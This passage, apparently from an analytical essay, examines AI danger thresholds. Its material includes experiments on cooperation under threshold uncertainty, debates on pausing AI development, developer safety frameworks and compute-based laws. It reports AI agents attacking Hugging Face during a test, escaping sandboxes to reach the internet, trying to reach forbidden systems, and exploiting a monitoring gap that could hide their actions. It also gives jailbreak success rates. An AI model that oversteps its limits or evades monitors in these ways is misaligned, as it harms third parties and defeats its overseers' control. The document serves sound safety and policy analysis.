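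Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how the amount of uncertainty about a threshold affects collective action. They put 500 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten more costing €1 each. Each chip contributed paid every group member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15. The students announced a group target and made nonbinding pledges of their own contributions. In some groups the threshold was 150 chips. In the rest, a computerised spinning wheel picked it from a known range after everyone had contributed.

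| Possible threshold, in chips | Groups that contributed enough to be sure of safety | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 condition still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, but with any wider range, catastrophe was almost guaranteed.

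Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp change between the second and third rows. An expensive chip costs a student €1 and returns €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, one more chip within that range cuts the chance of losing €15 by 1/*R*. The chip is worth buying, for a selfish student whose group has otherwise contributed enough, only if

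15 / *R* ≥ 0.95,

which means that *R* can be at most 15.8. A range of 10 chips is narrow enough, and a range of 20 is not.

The students lost a lot of money by failing to cooperate. When the threshold lay between 100 and 200, a group that bought every chip would have been safe, and each member would have left with €30. If they all bought only the cheap chips, each left with €20. But a student in a group that was buying every chip could save €0.95 by not buying one expensive chip. That would raise the risk by only one percentage point, an expected loss to that student of €0.15.

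*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether a warning would restore cooperation as a threshold came closer. The experiment involved 240 people in Australia, who played ten rounds in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could put up to $4 a round into a shared account. If the total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of these learned halfway through that the range was narrower.

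| What the group knew | Average total contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. It seems to have made groups safer too, but there were only ten groups in each condition, so that difference could be due to chance. The vaguer warning didn't reliably help, even though it removed 70% of the range.

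These results suggest that better forecasts of AI danger won't get developers to cooperate unless the forecasts are far more precise than any available now. Nobody can yet place a danger threshold to within 10%. The players also knew that every value in the range was equally likely, which is more than AI developers know. In a related experiment, groups coped especially badly when they didn't know the probabilities.

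The comparison with AI is loose, however, and some differences make cooperation among developers look harder. A generous student could make up for a stingy one, because only the total mattered. If one AI company crosses a danger threshold, its rivals' restraint doesn't make up for it. The students also agreed that there was a threshold and on what they would lose by missing it, while AI developers disagree about whether a threshold exists and what would happen if they crossed it.

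Other differences are more hopeful. Cooperation can survive more uncertainty about the threshold when the potential loss is larger. If the students had stood to lose €100 instead of €15, the same formula would allow a range of 105 chips, so even the widest range in the experiment would have been narrow enough for cooperation. Developers who believe they would die in the catastrophe therefore have a selfish reason to hold back, even when they are very unsure where the threshold is. That reason is weaker if they think losing the race would be almost as bad.

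Governments can also change the payoffs, which the students could not. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when fear of the threshold fails to deter people, other penalties have to. Their example is the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Countries could agree on a limit for AI and punish anyone who broke it. The limit would have to be measurable, but it would not have to be exactly at the danger threshold.

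### A halt that needs no date

According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky and Soares propose in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a worldwide treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure to support it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although they seem to want people to build superintelligence after a very long delay.

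Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, also wants companies to stop developing the most advanced models until it is safe to continue. She thinks people pay far too much attention to timelines. In her view, someone whose strategy changes with every new model should have allowed for more powerful models from the start. She has seen people drop projects that might have reached their peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which usually turned out to be worse.

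The case for an immediate halt depends on believing that the threshold may be very close and that crossing it would almost certainly be fatal. Someone who believes both doesn't need to know when AI will reach the threshold, because continuing is a bad bet whether it is one step away or ten. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe from crossing it at 5% would have to weigh that risk against what AI might achieve, and would want to know how soon AI would reach the threshold.

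Planning a halt still depends partly on dates, though. If a treaty takes five years to negotiate, campaigners need to know how likely AI is to cross the threshold first, and whether a quicker, weaker measure would be better. One reader told Elmore that forecasts had also persuaded people in government to take AI seriously. The countries that sign the treaty also have to choose where development stops, and halting at today's level assumes that today's AI hasn't already crossed the threshold.

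### Spreading the effort over many dates

Toby Ord thinks planners should take every credible date seriously. In his essay for Forethought, he imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't ignore the risk just because experts think it's also credible that the volcano won't erupt. Governments also can't wait for the uncertainty about AI to clear, because it probably won't until events are so close that only the bluntest measures are left.

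Although Ord wants governments to prepare for early AI, he thinks people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting projects that take longer, such as building an institution or founding a research field. He reckons that a book takes about five years to have an effect. A 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first reduces the book's expected value by 20%. If someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses that it would still be the best about half the time after accounting for the chance of early AI.

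A longer wait also changes which plans make sense. By 2035 different companies might lead AI, China might have overtaken the West in making chips, and high unemployment might have made voters much keener on regulation. Ord therefore advises against tailoring every plan to the people and companies that matter now. He wants the community as a whole to prepare for every date, but doesn't expect each person to do so.

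One reader agreed with most of Ord's essay but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. This reader gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. The reader argued that work aimed at early arrival is easier to plan, because less will have changed, and should do more good, because an early arrival would be more dangerous. Such work would also remain fairly useful if AI came later, whereas work aimed at later dates would be less useful if AI came early.

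Their disagreement is partly about probabilities. Suppose some work pays off only if AI arrives within five years and other work pays off only if it doesn't. At Ord's 20%, the work for early arrival has to do four times as much good when it pays off to be the better choice. At the reader's 50%, it only has to do slightly more good. (The two were forecasting different events, so this exaggerates how exactly their numbers compare.)

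Ord's portfolio makes sense only if the threshold's possible dates are spread widely enough that both early and late work have a good chance of mattering. If a catastrophe were almost certain within two years, the slower projects would be a waste. The portfolio also works only for effort that people can divide. Humanity can fund a one-year project and a ten-year project at the same time, but it can't both train a dangerous model and refrain from training it.

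Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence over a pause, because people expect a pause to end by itself, while ending a moratorium would require someone to make a convincing case. He hasn't settled on where to draw the line, which might be a ceiling on capability, a limit on how much AI improves each year, or a limit on the computing power used to automate AI research. Each option rests on a different guess about what the threshold depends on. A ceiling works only if people can set it below the threshold. A limit on yearly improvement would give them more time to notice that they were getting close, but wouldn't by itself keep them from crossing.

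He also thinks people give up too soon on checking whether countries are complying. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had to prove to each other that they had scrapped bombers. Someone eventually thought of sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces where the other side could see them. Countries might destroy matching numbers of AI chips in the same way.

### Moving the threshold

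Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks. This is attractive to a planner who doesn't know where the threshold is, because better-defended hospitals and power grids are useful whether a dangerous AI arrives next year, in 2050 or never.

Resilience helps only if the threshold depends on the defences, and if people get a chance to repair the damage and learn from it. Both conditions are plausible for hacking and for many biological attacks, but much less so for a superintelligence that could defeat every defence at once.

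Steady progress in AI would also erode the gains. If better defences mean that an attacker needs an AI with twice the time horizon, and the horizon doubles every four months, those defences delay the threat by four months. Defences that raise the requirement tenfold delay it by about 13 months. That could be enough time to fix a particular weakness, but defenders would have to keep improving, perhaps with the help of the same AI.

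### Counting the cost of delay

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to having a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He objects to comparing it to Russian roulette, because a person can decline to play. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them.

His simplest model considers only people alive now. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

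(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below 97% is worth taking if the only alternative is never to build it.

The more realistic choice is when to launch. Bostrom supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at a rate of about 2.5% a year. If the initial risk is *p*, the death rate is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ afterwards, and the risk shrinks at a continuous rate *r*, the best time to wait is

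*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no time at all if this comes out negative. With his death rates, the formula gives these waits:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
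| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when the risk is high and safety improves slowly. Waiting achieves little if safety research hardly works, unless the risk is very high, and a short wait is enough if the research works very fast.

Under the formula, if safety improves by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, whether it started at 20% or 80%. At that point, the harm from another year of ordinary deaths would equal the benefit of another year of safety improvements. If safety improves by 50% a year, the risk at the best launch time is about 3%.

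In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the rate of safety progress varies. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help them. He advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He also thinks the decision to launch should depend on tests rather than a date fixed in advance, though in his model a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time.

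Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this sort of argument for faster AI development abhorrent in the present circumstances. Another critic noticed that, for Bostrom, the risk could also mean the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, his simplest model would accept killing just under 97% of people now so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. The critic thinks almost everyone would find this monstrous.

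Bostrom leaves future generations out of his calculation, and including them could reverse the result. He showed in 2003 that very long delays could in theory be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely and we counted everyone who might live later. He advises readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* not to fixate on the numbers, and says the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also warns that a pause could come too early and discredit later ones, drive the work into secret military projects, or let chips and algorithms accumulate so that progress is explosive when the pause ends.

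Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause depends on when the danger begins. In his model, nothing catastrophic happens until someone launches the system, so developers can safely build AGI and then stop to study it. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, which shows that AI can do harm before its developer deploys it. If an AI can cross a danger threshold during training or testing, or if a narrower AI can cross one long before AGI, the pause would come too late.

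Bostrom expects most of the useful safety work to happen once AGI exists, while people who want to stop developing AGI now doubt that humanity would survive long enough to do it. This is their main practical disagreement, and knowing the date of AGI wouldn't settle it. It would help more to know whether researchers can study a system capable of AGI without giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe.

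## How developers and governments set thresholds in practice

The leading AI companies have promised to take certain precautions once their models reach certain abilities. They have not agreed to halt development or set a date for stopping. Karnofsky (2024) calls this kind of promise an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have precautions Y in place, delaying release if it needs more time. The commitment includes no date, so someone who expects AGI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2050 can both sign it. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the aim as preparing for catastrophic risks without slowing AI development unnecessarily.

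### From a capability to a rule

A developer starts by naming a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. It then chooses tests that any model with this capability should pass. If a model fails one of them, the developer can treat it as below the threshold, assuming the testers got the model to perform as well as it could. If the model passes them all, it may still lack the capability, but the developer takes precautions anyway. This is called a rule-out test because the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold to avoid the precautions.

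The developer also needs a safety margin, since models improve between tests and precautions take time to build. Suppose effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, the developer tests every *a* months, and the precautions take *b* months to put in place. At each test, the model then has to be below the threshold by a factor of at least

*g*^((*a* + *b*)/12).

At the growth rate in Crox's comparison, 10.7-fold a year, a developer that tests every six months and needs three months to prepare must keep a margin of about 5.9-fold. If the precautions take a year to build, the margin rises to about 35-fold. A developer can therefore make an if-then commitment without forecasting a date, but it must estimate the rate of progress and roughly how far away the threshold is.

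Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold margin. A year later, the company replaced the margin with a general requirement to estimate how further progress would affect the model. In its public log of such changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not confidently predict such margins with its techniques.

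### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

OpenAI's safety framework has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

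In November 2025, OpenAI rated its newest coding model below High, the lower threshold, but expected later models to cross it soon. On 5 February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the severely harmful cyberattacks OpenAI had studied each required three skills: discovering flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI chose a benchmark for each skill. Doing well on all three was necessary for a High rating for cyber capability but did not prove that a model deserved one, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack. The previous model had fallen short on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three benchmarks, so OpenAI took precautions without definitive evidence that the model was High.

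GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the consistency benchmark, and its predecessor scored 87%. Each model had three tries at each of 34 challenges, so the difference is about three tries out of 102 and could easily be chance. OpenAI also considers other evidence, so those tries may not have decided the rating, but a model's rating can change even when its ability has barely changed.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with several layers of safeguards against attackers. It had a commercial reason not to wait, since *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) described the model as a solid advance over its rivals. In March OpenAI extended the safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them.

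OpenAI had much less notice for the higher threshold, Critical. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's judgement | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex might be High | Released it with extra safeguards |
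| 7 August | Astra might be Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and monitored all its work as an agent |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Planned a general release, with the most advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers |
| By 27 October | GPT-6.1 Terra is Critical | Released it widely with Astra's protections |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber is Critical | Released it to a few vetted customers |

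The first warning about Critical came about six months after the High rating, and the declaration followed 25 days later. OpenAI gave the warning before the public could use Astra, but after it had built a model that might already have the capability. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI's rules call for it to halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI paused the work that fell short of its new requirements and continued the rest.

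OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the final rating. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but it might have seen some of them in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. Astra found and used two unknown flaws while attempting it. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system. Later results fit the rating, as researchers using GPT-6 Cyber built working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

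Once a model is Critical, the public's safety depends on its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra, an attacker with ten tries would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other safeguards against such an attacker, including software that screens conversations and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts.

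The rating also quickly stopped being exceptional. Eight weeks after declaring its first Critical model, OpenAI was selling Terra for $1 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) and suggesting that customers use it to process invoices.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's longest pause that year began after it linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped running its best models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the attack and the early evidence about Astra.

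Astra was not involved in the attack, and OpenAI had rated none of its earlier models above High, so models below the Critical threshold had apparently already broken into a real company.

Another pause followed in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI reported finding no easy route that agents could have used without its monitors detecting them.

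In a pilot review earlier in the year, outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

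OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. A month earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model yet. In a simulation of the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden systems 56% of the time, while the original Astra never tried. A good result for one model is evidently a poor guide to how its successor will behave.

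Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of the pauses followed incidents and the shelving followed a failed test, but none of these decisions followed a forecast. The pauses were also short, since 11 days is about a tenth of the time it takes the time horizon to double.

By November, OpenAI was describing separate precautions for research, internal use and public release, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

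### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument resembles the minefield analogy of Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version.

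Anthropic (2026) said it also made the change because thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Slow laboratory trials had not settled the question.

A company can take precautions despite this ambiguity, as Anthropic did. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, and its own uncertainty weakened that case. Similarly, students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment stopped cooperating when they weren't sure where the threshold was. Anthropic also says it could not meet some of the later requirements alone. The RAND research institute considers security against the most capable state hackers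 "currently not possible".

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong case that the model is safe. Both require Anthropic to forecast what its rivals will build, so the commitment depends on the kind of prediction that if-then rules were supposed to avoid.

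Version 3.0 also concedes that Anthropic can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe, and the company has kept rewriting what should trigger that argument. These are its successive definitions for AI research:

| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, with a higher threshold for dramatically faster progress |
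| 3.0, February | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April | The same idea, with a clarification that it means progress in AI's abilities and not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July | Models that could replace all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation |

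The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives an example of doubling the pace of progress. If computing and algorithms normally each improve threefold in a year, their combined gain is ninefold, and at double the pace it is 81-fold. In those terms, METR's November estimate of 1.9 times the normal pace is a 65-fold gain, with an interval of 27-fold to 470-fold. Under the policy, AI wouldn't cross the threshold merely by offsetting a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic admits in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

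Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help for people with basic technical training, and Anthropic has had protections against this in place since May 2025. The higher one concerns new weapons. In February it applied to AI that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May 2026 the AI has to be able to replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom such a team would otherwise need. That seems harder to reach, but the damage now has to be only comparable to that of COVID-19.

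### Can developers hold themselves to a threshold?

Critics suspect that companies move their thresholds when their models get close, and Anthropic's timing in February looks bad. On February 10 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this ability was getting harder to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold, along with a commitment to argue in detail, once a model crossed it, that Anthropic had reduced the risk of misaligned AI.

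Anthropic can reply that it had already stopped relying on the threshold. It had promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each clearly stronger model, whether or not the model reached the threshold, and version 3.0 of its policy added broader risk reports every three to six months. There were also good reasons to drop some old thresholds. The 2023 policy required stricter protections for AI that could copy itself and survive without human help, but Anthropic later decided that the specified abilities weren't dangerous enough to justify those protections.

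One proposal for preventing drift is to follow the commitments people would have written years ago, when they had less to lose by being strict. Someone in 2020 might have demanded a halt as soon as AI showed deceptive behaviour, which it has since done. But the example of self-copying AI suggests that people are also bad at choosing thresholds years ahead.

OpenAI is changing its framework too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the rewrite began after Astra approached the top cyber threshold. OpenAI says the old framework was too narrow. Some of the new rules are expensive, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

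Strict thresholds can also make developers less honest. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, relays Anthropic's argument that a company has a reason not to declare that a threshold has been reached if doing so triggers very costly measures or a pause. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy, but came to think it better for Anthropic to drop its old promise openly than to keep it and find an excuse when the time came. They still think that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy, which let it relax its precautions if competitors didn't match them. Anthropic did pause in the summer, after it had dropped the promise, which suggests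 that a company's willingness to stop may depend more on recent problems than on its written commitments.

Tests also cover only the dangers on a developer's list. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and no longer mentioned cyber operations, which the company had previously been assessing. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic thought these unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Five months later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. The break-ins show that a developer can drop a danger from its list shortly before that danger starts causing trouble. They don't show that the list was wrong, since they weren't catastrophic and the policy does cover misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems.

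The complaint that developers assess their own work is harder to answer. Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model above the AI research threshold and leaves out important information, and the company largely decides whether a report meets both conditions. Since April, a trust that helps oversee the company has also been able to request a review. Anthropic says no well-established organisations exist to do this work, and that third parties should eventually judge every leading developer, probably under national regulation. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

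### What a law can count

Legislators can hardly write a danger threshold into law if developers can't tell whether they have crossed it, so laws use things that officials can count. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶, and it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 also uses revenue.

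A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, from the number of chips and how long they will run, and an accountant can check revenue. Neither number measures danger. Revenue mainly shows who can afford to comply, and training compute shows who is probably building the most capable models. The laws use these proxies to decide which developers to cover, then require those developers to publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which leaves the companies to find the danger threshold.

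Better algorithms gradually weaken any limit on computing power. If they make computing three times as effective each year, as Epoch AI's data suggested, then after about two years a developer can get the same ability from a tenth of the computing power. A limit on the computing power used in training also doesn't account for what a model gains by computing for longer before it answers.

Current laws use computing limits to decide who has to file reports, but the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, would use them to prevent dangerous AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes banning training runs above 10²⁷ operations and systems that run at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The limit on running speed would restrict models that rely on heavy computing after training. Inspectors could enforce both limits without agreeing on when AGI will arrive or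 what it is.

Suppose governments limit training compute to a hundredth of what a dangerous model would need today. With algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, in a little over four years developers could build that model without exceeding the limit. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit without knowing how much margin was left.
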